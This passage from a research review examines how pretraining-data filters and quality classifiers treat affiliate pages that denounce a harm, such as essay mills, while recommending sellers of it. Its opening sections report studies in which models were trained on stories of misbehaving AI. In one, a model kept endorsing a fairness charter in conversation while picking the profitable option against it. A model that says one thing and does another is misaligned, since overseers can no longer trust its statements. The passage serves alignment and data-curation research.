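The invented page has these elements in a different order: first the objection to buying an essay, then a reason to set it aside ("deadlines pile up"), and then the decision to go ahead. This is closer to the stories of badly behaved AI, which also explain why the AI didn't take the better option. Based on that comparison, we should expect the page to have a small effect that doesn't spread far, rather than the large benefit of the good stories, even though it also contains a moral judgment.

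The comparison is limited because these stories, like the earlier documents about Claude, described an AI's behavior, which an affiliate page doesn't. The questions also offered only two answers, so they measured which one a model would choose, not what it would do unprompted. Filtering by word list removed favorable discussion of AI along with the unfavorable, so it is hard to say which part of the missing text had caused the damage.

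Post-training narrowed the differences without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included good stories. The model whose pretraining included bad stories did worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training but better after it.

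The researchers also tried adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training. This took about a tenth as many machine-written tokens as spreading them throughout training, and it shifted the base models more in both directions. After post-training, the model trained on good stories throughout made the harmful choice 13.2% of the time, and the one trained on them only at the end made it 15.2% of the time.

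### Tests on larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, repeated part of this work with a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers gave one copy 230,000 of the good stories, another the same number of bad ones, and a third neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on math, code and similar problems, with no safety training.

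On the original two-choice questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than before. On tests less similar to the stories, the differences mostly disappeared. In ordinary chat, both copies trained on stories behaved as well as or better than the copy with no stories, and on one broad test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on the bad stories scored higher than the one trained on the good stories. When the models worked as agents on longer tasks, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

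OpenAI suggests that both sets may have helped by making AI misbehavior more prominent in the model, which could then learn good behavior faster in later training. But it calls the experiments preliminary and says it has no good explanation for the results. If the suggestion is right, the topic of a text can matter more than its attitude. A large model might then learn from affiliate pages mainly that essay mills are an ethical issue, and later training would determine how it acted on that.

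Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested models with up to 110 billion parameters on a conflict between a stated rule and a profitable alternative. The models acted as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages in an invented world. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fair rules for sharing the work without regard to price. A second set described clerks who always keep costs down.

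The largest model was midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then trained on 8,192 examples of assignments. In every example, the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples alone didn't establish which rule to follow. When the charter and the lowest price later favored different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the clerk picked the cheaper crew against the charter.

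In conversation, the model endorsed the charter about as often as before and still claimed to prefer rules to profit. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned in writing often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

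This is the clearest case in these experiments of a model continuing to state a norm while acting on an incentive that contradicts it. A model could likewise call essay mills dishonest and still recommend them, if it learned how to during training.

However, web pages are not very likely to do that by themselves. The 164 examples came last in training and showed the model doing the exact task the researchers tested. A commercial assistant's last training examples come from its developers, and many show it declining harmful requests. If a few examples can override 190 million tokens about a charter, a few good ones might override many affiliate pages.

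That protection may depend on the examples covering the right situations. Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's rules out of the assignment examples, so the models saw them only in the documents. The documents raised the share of correct choices on those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion parameters. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions. An assistant whose safety training covers weapons and fraud but never mentions essay mills could be in a similar position. Most of what it had read against essay mills would be description, while every ranked list of them would be a worked example of recommending one.

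The setting was artificial, and the researchers trained only one model for most conditions. They also note that leading developers may have better methods than the public ones they used. Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, says that leading companies now use such techniques in production, but that the techniques are "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once a model has gone through a company's full post-training.

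### The case for keeping some harmful text

Some independent evidence supports the finding that a model can be worse when trained without harmful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to a filtered collection of web pages. They trained a model with about a billion parameters on each mixture, varying the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% while keeping the amount of filtered text the same.

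More 4chan text in the pretraining data generally made the base models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to correct. The researchers tried several corrections, including training on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried *steering*, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with toxic text and pushes the activity the other way as the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts about demographic groups.

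| Pretraining data | No correction | Training on pairs | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages only | 41.40 | 38.86 | 36.30 | 19.82 |
| 10% posts from 4chan | 49.50 | 27.45 | 16.25 | 2.63 |

Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score to 2.63 but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Weak steering made its predictions only slightly worse, and still left it less toxic than the model trained without 4chan posts was under strong steering. Training on examples of good answers, without pairs, helped much less, lowering the score to 37.62 with 4chan posts and 39.27 without.

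The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than separate internal directions, so rare concepts have to share directions. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, pushing against that direction damages both. With more training examples, a concept gets a more separate direction. This happened in a very small artificial model. In the larger models, simple detectors distinguished toxic text from other text better if the model had been trained on 4chan data. With steering, the benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, then shrank.

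By the same reasoning, a model trained on many condemn-and-promote pages might form a clearer concept of an advertisement disguised as advice, and developers could then train it not to write that way. But 4chan posts are openly abusive, so toxicity is a fairly simple concept to learn and test for, whereas an affiliate page shares most of its sentences with honest reviews. Developers would also have to do the corrective training. Without it, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic, and a model trained on affiliate pages might be more inclined to follow an objection with a list.

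The argument for keeping harmful text is weaker when the danger comes from what a model knows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that filtering is still the safer option for dangerous capabilities, because current post-training safeguards aren't robust enough. It acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. It also finds that filtering achieves most of its effect early, so a developer could restore such information later at a reasonable cost, but doing so would still be expensive for someone trying to misuse the model.

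Commercial filtering doesn't yet target harms as specific as essay mills. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data, and sexual and other unsuitable content, but leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

Sellers' names are a simpler problem than attitudes. A student gains nothing from an assistant that knows Quillmoor's prices, and a model that never saw the name in training can't recommend the company from memory, whatever it says about cheating. Filtering individual words or sentences could in principle delete the ranked list of sellers and keep the condemnation above it, whereas filtering whole pages means keeping or removing both.

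## Tests of harm filters on text that discusses a harm

A filter that keeps or removes whole pages has to separate text that promotes a harm from text that reports or opposes it, which is difficult because the two share much of their vocabulary. Philosophers of language draw a related distinction between *use* and *mention*. In "Bananas have a peel", the speaker uses the first word to talk about fruit, while in "'Bananas' has seven letters", the speaker mentions it to talk about the word itself. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to harmful language. Someone who calls a vaccine an experimental gene therapy uses the phrase, but someone who corrects the claim has to mention it. A filter that removes pages based on the phrase alone will remove the correction along with the false claim.

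The invented page about essay-writing services contains a sentence that opposes contract cheating ("Handing in work that someone else wrote is dishonest") and one that encourages it ("Try Quillmoor"). A filter that judged every sentence correctly would still need a rule for deciding what to do with the whole page.

### Three kinds of filter and the invented page

The simplest harm filters are word lists. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested two that developers have used on training data. One consists mostly of sexual terms, and its most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". The other consists mostly of racist and misogynist terms. Neither list is likely to match anything on the essay page. An article ranking nudify services and a school's letter warning parents about them might well both contain "nude", in which case the first list would flag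 both.

Toxicity classifiers score the tone of a passage. The best known is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identifies 29 papers that used it to filter pretraining data. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive people out of the conversation. Affiliate marketers have good reason to be polite, so their pages should score low for toxicity.

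Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text. On the very short invented page, that would reach roughly to the end of the second seller's entry. On an article of normal length that opened with its disapproval, the score might cover only that disapproval. Developers can avoid this by splitting a page into pieces and scoring each one, but no piece of a list of friendly recommendations is rude. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, but datasets that developers have already filtered with it will remain in use.

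Real advertisements can get past harm filters. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl. None of the four flagged an advertisement for cannabis gummies that included brand names, but one of the classifiers flagged a description of how to examine a wart.

A document-level classifier processes a whole page, or a long part of it, so its output can in principle reflect the page's purpose. The table lists the verdicts that seem likely based on published descriptions of each kind of filter.

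| Filter | What it measures | Essay page | Similar page about nudify services |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | Presence of single words | Keep | Remove if it contains a listed word |
| Toxicity score | Rudeness of a short passage | Keep | Keep, unless the wording is crude |
| Document-level classifier | Subject and apparent intent | Uncertain | Uncertain |

### Safe, topical and toxic pages

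Mendu, Yenala and colleagues built two document-level filters at Microsoft, described in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025). They argued that most existing tools classify text only as safe or toxic, and so may flag an article on suicide prevention because it contains the term "self-harm". Their scheme has three classes. *Safe* pages have nothing to do with a harm. *Topical* pages discuss one neutrally or critically, as news reports and health advice do. *Toxic* pages promote a harm or help people carry it out.

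A page gets one of these labels for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. Under illegal activities, for example, an introduction to ethical hacking is topical and a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic.

To make a test set, the researchers drew a million random pages from Common Crawl and used GPT-4o to pick out about 50,000 that had any connection to these harms. They chose 491 pages, including some unrelated ones for variety. Two experts, each with more than five years of experience assessing such content, labeled every page independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is fairly high, but the experts still disagreed about some pages even with written guidelines.

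The first filter is a prompt that gives GPT-4o the guidelines and some worked examples. Mendu and colleagues measured it with an *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged pages that are toxic, and *recall*, the share of toxic pages that the filter flags.

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a filter needs both high precision and high recall to do well.

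| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| The prompt, with Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| The prompt, with Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The prompt with GPT-4o caught 79 of every 100 toxic pages in the test set, and Perspective caught 51. For every 100 toxic pages, each also wrongly flagged 12 or 13 other pages. Most of Perspective's errors were therefore toxic pages it missed, even though the researchers had split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score.

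The score of 0.83 may somewhat overstate how well the prompt works, because the researchers describe revising it to do better on this same set. The results for other models also show how much the prompt depends on the model they tuned it for. The prompt scored 0.77 on illegal activities, the category closest to most of the services discussed so far. The set had only 21 toxic pages in that category, so a few different answers would change the score noticeably.

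Running GPT-4o on billions of pages would be very expensive, so the researchers trained a much smaller model, HarmFormer, as the second filter, using about 253,000 pages with labels from the prompt. Its F1 score was 0.85, but the test labels also came from the prompt, so the score shows that HarmFormer imitates the prompt well, including its mistakes.

Many of those mistakes involved reporting pages, Mendu and colleagues' term for pages that describe a hateful statement or a violent incident without defending it. They attribute the prompt's weaker result on hate and violence (an F1 score of 0.67) and most of HarmFormer's false alarms to such pages. Both filters were instructed or trained to separate discussing a harm from promoting it, but they still went wrong most often on these pages.

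The researchers then used the prompt to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The last two are public training datasets that their makers had already filtered.

| Source | Toxic, all harms | Topical, all harms | Toxic, sexual | Toxic, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

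Sexual content is much rarer in the two filtered datasets, as expected after filtering with lists of sexual words. Toxic pages about illegal activities are about as common as in the raw crawl. The exact percentages are uncertain because the labels come from the prompt itself, but the pattern, like the earlier examples, suggests that existing filters do little about pages that politely promote something illegal.

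Topical pages are two to three times as common in the filtered datasets as in Common Crawl, where news, health and law make up less of the text. In C4 and FineWeb, topical pages outnumber toxic pages by about three to one. A filter that mistook topical pages for toxic ones could therefore remove a lot of useful material.

### A page that fits two classes

A page that condemns a harm while promoting it has a topical tone but a toxic purpose. Mendu and colleagues' scheme implies that purpose should determine the label, because its toxic class for illegal activities explicitly includes promoting darknet markets. But the published description has no rule for pages that both condemn and promote a harm, and two careful labelers could reasonably disagree about one.

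The nudify articles that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found can be hard to classify because they recommend tools for undressing women and later tell readers to get permission. The recommendations resemble the scheme's toxic class for sexual content, which includes making non-consensual acts seem normal. The advice about permission resembles the topical class, which includes relationship education that focuses on consent.

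Another problem is that the scheme doesn't mention cheating on coursework, so a filter might label the invented page safe without weighing the condemnation against the list. The 0-to-5 scale in *Safety Pretraining* didn't mention such cheating either.

Filters tend to flag pages that report on a harm by mistake, because these pages contain alarming words despite their harmless purpose. With an affiliate page that condemns a harm while promoting it, the likely mistake is to keep the page, because it uses responsible language for a commercial purpose. A developer who corrected the first error by making the filter treat disapproving language as a sign that a page is harmless would make the second error more common.

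### Whose text the filters remove

Filters that miss advertisements still remove a lot of harmless text, and they do so unevenly. To measure these losses, Stranisci and Hardmeier first surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and sorted the methods for dealing with harmful text into eight types. They found no such methods in the reports for ten of the models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

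The researchers then tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They matched the names of people in each sample to a database of gender and origin, which gave about 128,000 mentions per sample. "Postcolonial" in their results covers people from formerly colonized countries and some ethnic minorities in the West, such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that six of the filters removed.

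| Filter | Western men | Postcolonial men | Western women | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

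The harm filters generally removed more mentions of women than of men. Part of the difference may come from sexual content that developers wanted to remove, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women affected. The filters also differed in what they caught. Profanity Check, the one filter missing from the table, flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

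The last two rows are quality filters, which removed far more text and affected men most. They are a poor substitute for harm filters. The filter based on Wikipedia kept about nine in ten of the sentences that the other tools had flagged as harmful.

These figures count mentions of people well known enough to have a database entry, so they don't show how much text by members of each group the filters remove. The later study by Stranisci and colleagues also covered general terms for gender and origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

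That study also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an ordinary error rate. The students agreed moderately with each other, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance.

Their reasons show that people can disagree about advertisements too. They marked some sexual services advertisements for removal because the text treated women as goods. They marked others to keep, including one for "professional, attractive" call girls in Hyderabad, because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. All four filters had passed that sentence. A developer who wants to remove promotion of harmful services therefore has to decide first which services count as harmful.

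### Counterspeech

*Counterspeech* is writing that challenges hateful or false statements, and it often has to repeat them. In a 2024 study, Gligorić and colleagues used pairs of harmful statements and replies. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited participants wrote the replies to misinformation. An ideal filter would flag every original statement and none of the replies.

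GPT-4 misclassified 8.89% of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.21% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech. A fake-news classifier flagged 97.93% of the replies to misinformation, so it was flagging almost anything on the subject.

The models made fewer mistakes when a reply attacked the falsehood with words like "fake" or "lies" than when it corrected the facts politely. If strong condemnation makes a filter less likely to flag a page, a dishonest publisher could get an affiliate page past it by denouncing essay mills more fiercely in the first paragraph and leaving the ranked list unchanged.

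Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors with a prompt that explained the use-mention distinction, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. The error rate fell from 8.89% to 1.55% on replies to hate speech, and from 10.21% to 4.18% on replies to misinformation. Detection of actual hate speech also fell slightly, from 80.00% to 77.61%.

That tradeoff looks good for sincere replies, which were the only kind in the test. The researchers warn that their fix might also let through harmful content written as counterspeech, and their data could not show how often. A page that condemns a harm in order to promote it is roughly this kind of content.

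Later audits found the problem in commercial products too. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Perspective. They examined 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged as hate speech. Counterspeech accounted for 6% to 9% of each service's mistakes, and plain descriptive statements for 9% to 35%. The services relied heavily on words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "jews".

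The same audit also found that words such as "lucky", "health" and "respect" made the services more likely to pass hateful text. Sales copy is full of pleasant words, so a classifier with this weakness might be especially likely to pass a line such as "Friendly support at any hour", although the audit did not test advertisements.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) reported a similar difficulty with slurs that members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. It compared the judgments of eight language-model systems on 300 posts with those of people from these groups. Agreement ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers had built it to check requests to chatbots, not free-standing posts.

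Most of the systems in that audit date from around 2024, and the strongest current models might do much better. But a filter for pretraining data has to process billions of pages, so developers usually need a small one that uses little compute.

### Lenient and strict filters

Chance and Chang also tried to correct one of the systems, Google's ShieldGemma, by adding a sentence to its instructions saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its judgments matched people's more often overall because it had been too strict before, but it had mostly become more lenient toward everything and was no better at telling the two uses apart.

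A filter for pages about a harmful service could have the same problem. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 pages that condemn essay mills are honest and the other 300 are affiliate pages. Those numbers are invented, as are the removal rates below.

| Filter | Honest pages kept | Affiliate pages kept | Affiliate share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient: removes 5% of honest and 20% of affiliate pages | 665 | 240 | 27% |
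| Strict: removes 40% of honest and 80% of affiliate pages | 420 | 60 | 13% |
| Discerning: removes 5% of honest and 80% of affiliate pages | 665 | 60 | 8% |

The strict filter removes 180 more advertisements than the lenient one, but also 245 more honest warnings. That could be a bad exchange if, as *Safety Pretraining* found, a model trained only on the safest pages is worse at resisting harmful requests. Changing a filter's strictness can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. To get the results in the third row, a developer would need a signal that differs between the two kinds of page. Disapproval doesn't, since all 1,000 pages express it.

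The ranked list is a more promising signal. A filter could check separately whether a page disapproves of a service and whether it directs readers to a seller, and act only on the second result. This would keep the news report and the teaching page. The filter would still need to detect promotion that text extraction had partly removed. The commercial-bias labels of some quality classifiers might help with this.

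We don't know how well any current filter would do on pages that condemn a harm while promoting it, because none of these test sets has a category for them. Mendu and colleagues' 491 pages may include a few, since most came from a random sample of the web, but the researchers did not label or count them. Stranisci and colleagues judged single sentences, which can't show a conflict between one part of a page and another. The other test sets consist mainly of short posts, comments and replies.

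Researchers could easily make a suitable test set by collecting several hundred affiliate pages that condemn what they sell and making two edited copies of each, one without the promotion and one without the disapproval. If a filter kept the original but removed the copy without the disapproval, the advertisement would be passing the filter because of the disapproval. If the filter removed the copy without the promotion, it would probably remove honest warnings too.

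## What quality classifiers do with promotional pages

Pages that pass the harm filters go on to a quality classifier, which developers rely on to remove sales copy that simpler rules miss. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes building a quality classifier for a Turkish model because rule-based filters kept gambling, SEO and advertising text as long as it was grammatical.

Rules for English text have the same weakness. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes filters that drop a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The invented page about essay-writing services would probably pass all three tests, because two of its seven lines end in periods, no lines repeat, and all are longer than 30 characters.

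*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines a page's quality as its predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is a proxy for how well the finished model will do on standard tests. A dishonest page can be high quality in this sense.

### Two widely used classifiers

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the FineWeb team had Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They prompted it to build up each score criterion by criterion, and to emphasize grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that highly technical pages wouldn't get all the highest scores. The team then trained the classifier, a much smaller model, on 410,000 of the ratings and used it to score the whole dataset. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

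On the other 50,000 pages, the small model's decisions to keep or drop a page had an F1 score of 0.82. The researchers treated Llama's ratings as correct, so the score shows only that the small model matches Llama fairly well. The filter does improve results on tests that developers care about. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb.

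*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that the underlying model can process only 512 tokens at a time. If a developer doesn't split long pages, the score covers only the first few hundred words. An affiliate article that spends those words explaining why cheating is wrong could be scored on that explanation alone, without the ranked list that follows.

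The classifier from *DataComp-LM* (2024), usually called the DCLM classifier, learned to distinguish 200,000 positive examples from 200,000 random web pages. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of requests to an assistant and the answers. The other half were questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, paired with their top-voted answers. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the positive set as mostly conversations with GPT-4. The classifier weighs single words and pairs of neighboring words, and developers typically keep the top-scoring 10% of pages.

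This design has spread. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the DCLM classifier alongside one of its own, and the Olmo 3 classifier learned from similar text.

The FineWeb-Edu score reflects how much a text seems to teach, and the DCLM score reflects how closely its words resemble a helpful answer. Neither measures why someone wrote the page, so an affiliate article written only to earn commission can score well on both.

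The DCLM classifier may even favor the format of the invented page, whose title is a question that the first paragraph answers and explains. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the positive set is mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little encyclopedic prose. News reports may score lower for the same reason. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines some of the classifier's odd decisions and suggests that it learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality, because news is common in the random web pages and rare in the positive set.

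### How the classifiers change the mix of pages

Wettig and colleagues built a tool called WebOrganizer that assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. They had a large Llama model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate it. They applied these classifiers to about 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been deduplicated and filtered with rules. They then used each quality classifier to select the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens, and compared the mix of topics and formats in each selection.

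| Format | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News article | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam or advertisement | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Both classifiers remove a lot of promotion by sharply cutting product pages. But listicles, the format closest to the invented page, kept their share of the text. The researchers kept about 15% of the text overall, and the DCLM classifier kept about the same percentage of the text in listicles but only about 6.5% of the text in news articles. A ranked list of essay mills may therefore be more likely to survive filtering than a newspaper's report on them.

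The classifiers differ in their effect on topics. WebOrganizer puts gambling under games, and it might put an article about nudify services under adult content or software.

| Topic | Before | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and jobs | 5.5% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Games, including gambling | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Adult | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Being about essay mills could help a page pass FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which favors pages about education, but hurt its chances with DCLM's. The pattern is reversed for pages about casinos and possibly nudify services. A publisher's essay-mill articles could therefore end up in FineWeb-Edu and its casino articles in DCLM.

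These figures describe whole categories, and most listicles have nothing to do with harmful services. A classifier could also keep a category's share steady while replacing its worst pages with better ones. To measure how much of each classifier's benefit comes from its mix of topics and formats, Wettig and colleagues trained models on randomly chosen pages in the same proportions. The mix alone produced 84% of the average improvement on nine tests for FineWeb-Edu, but only 35% for DCLM, so much of DCLM's benefit comes from which pages it picks within a category. The figures don't show whether it drops most affiliate listicles and keeps the useful ones or does the opposite.

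The labels also make these pages hard to find. WebOrganizer reserves its spam category for pages that consist primarily of spam, stuffed keywords or short advertisements, so a page with several paragraphs about honesty might not qualify. Each page is labeled only with its most prominent format. The format classifier matched the large model's label on 91.8% of the pages where that model was at least 75% confident, but about a fifth of pages fell below that threshold.

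### Whether machine-written articles score well

Articles like the ones marketers ordered on Blackbox.ai tend to be fluent, orderly and full of explanation, so a quality classifier might score them highly, even though the marketers weren't trying to get them into training data. No published study appears to have tested this on affiliate articles.

In the closest test, which used ordinary web pages, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 pages from FineWeb in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two related Nvidia classifiers rose more, from just under 1.2 to about 1.6. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas. At the usual cutoff of 3, about 6% of the pages qualified for FineWeb-Edu only after being rewritten.

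Some of the error seems to come from the ratings that such classifiers learn to imitate. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages, using the same instructions the language model had received. The human scores were on average 0.77 points lower than the model's. The sample consisted of pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on a typical page.

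This supports the part of the hypothesis about style, since rewriting by a model raised scores and was designed not to add information, though it may have changed some of the content. But the average of 1.49 is still far below 3, and most rewritten pages would have failed. Wikipedia's neutral tone also differs from an affiliate article's. A "Try Quillmoor" button and a discount code might lower a score by more than good organization raises it.

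Many of the DCLM classifier's positive examples are a chatbot's answers. An article by a similar chatbot would share many of their words and phrases, which would tend to raise its score. Phrases like "best value" would tend to lower it, because they are common on the product pages that this classifier mostly removes. Either effect could be larger.

There is some evidence that a page can pass quality filters without making sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) studied Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of machine-made nonsense. It found a page of this nonsense in FineWeb, where the language filter had classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. In a reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline, 3.0% of the maze pages in the archive passed. That rate is low, and FineWeb has not been through the educational filter, but coherent articles about essay mills should pass more often than random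 sentences did.

*ReScraper* (2026) uses a model to judge cleaned web text. The model is instructed not to prefer a text because it reads smoothly, to remove spam and advertisements, and to keep anything a reader could learn from. Under these instructions, an affiliate article with a real explanation and a ranked list could be removed as advertising or kept for its explanation.

Researchers could test the hypothesis with little effort. They could collect affiliate articles about the same services, some written by people and some by chatbots, and score them with both classifiers. They could then score each article again, once without its list and once without its explanation. Scoring honest news reports on the same services would show whether the classifiers score the marketers' version higher. Some of the chatbot articles could come from the shared Blackbox.ai chats, with the marketers' prompts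 removed.

### Older filters and newer attempts to recover pages

Filters from before 2024 were somewhat harder on businesses than on individuals. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites where the creators describe themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six filters judged quality and four checked that the text was English.

One of the six filters was a set of rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words that DeepMind had used for a model called Gopher. These rules removed 40% of pages from sites in a group typified by the words "online" and "store", but 19% from a group of blogs. They removed 28.3% of organizations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. Among pages on the same topic, nearly all the filters also removed a larger share of organizations' pages than of individuals'. Organizations' pages tended to be shorter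 and more repetitive, which the rules penalize.

An affiliate marketer can avoid much of this by writing a long post in the style of a personal blog. Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the text in Wettig and colleagues' data, more than any other format, and the DCLM classifier raised their share to 26.0%.

The older quality classifiers treated news differently from DCLM. Several were trained on pages that Reddit users or Wikipedia articles linked to, and Lucy and colleagues found that these classifiers gave news sites high scores. The choice of reference text can therefore affect how much honest reporting about a harmful trade stays in the data alongside the trade's own promotion.

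More recent projects try to recover useful pages that strict filters throw away. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) used an Amazon web collection sorted into 200 quality levels. Conventional pipelines draw mainly on the top level. The researchers took pages from the nine levels below it and kept those with desirable labels, such as deeper reasoning or information that doesn't go out of date. Their best filter improved results by an average of 12.1% on reasoning and 9.5% on coding, compared with using the same nine levels unfiltered. It also beat the unfiltered top level on both.

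*CuraWeb* loosened the rules themselves. Its revised set kept 87.3% of documents, while the traditional set would have kept 32.6%. It dropped a rule against pages made almost entirely of bullet points, for example, because that rule also removed technical outlines. The developers acknowledge that looser rules let in more poor pages, so they then use a model to score the remaining pages on writing, coherence, completeness and safety.

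Neither project tested a filter for commercial motive. *CuraWeb* gives each page nine quality scores, and Varshney and colleagues chose among labels for reasoning, educational level, timeliness and similar properties. A well-written promotional article on whether essay services count as cheating is complete, polite and unlikely to go out of date, so these methods might recover it along with honest articles on the same subject.

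### Scoring commercial bias separately

A developer who wants to remove disguised advertisements needs a score designed for that purpose. *PROPELLA-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) presents small language models that replace a single quality score with 18 labels for each document, two of which are especially relevant here.

*Commercial bias* has five levels, from "none" to "pure marketing". The second-highest, "heavy", includes marketing articles disguised as information and heavily biased product comparisons. *Content safety* also has five levels, from "safe" to "illegal", and its guidelines distinguish educational discussion of a harmful subject from promotion of it. The table shows the labels that several kinds of page would probably get under the published guidelines.

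| Page | Commercial bias | Content safety |
|---|---|---|
| Invented essay-mill page | Heavy | Safe |
| "Best undressing apps" article with advice on permission | Heavy | Unsafe for work, harmful or illegal |
| Essay mill's own sales page | Pure marketing | Safe |
| News report on essay mills | None | Safe |

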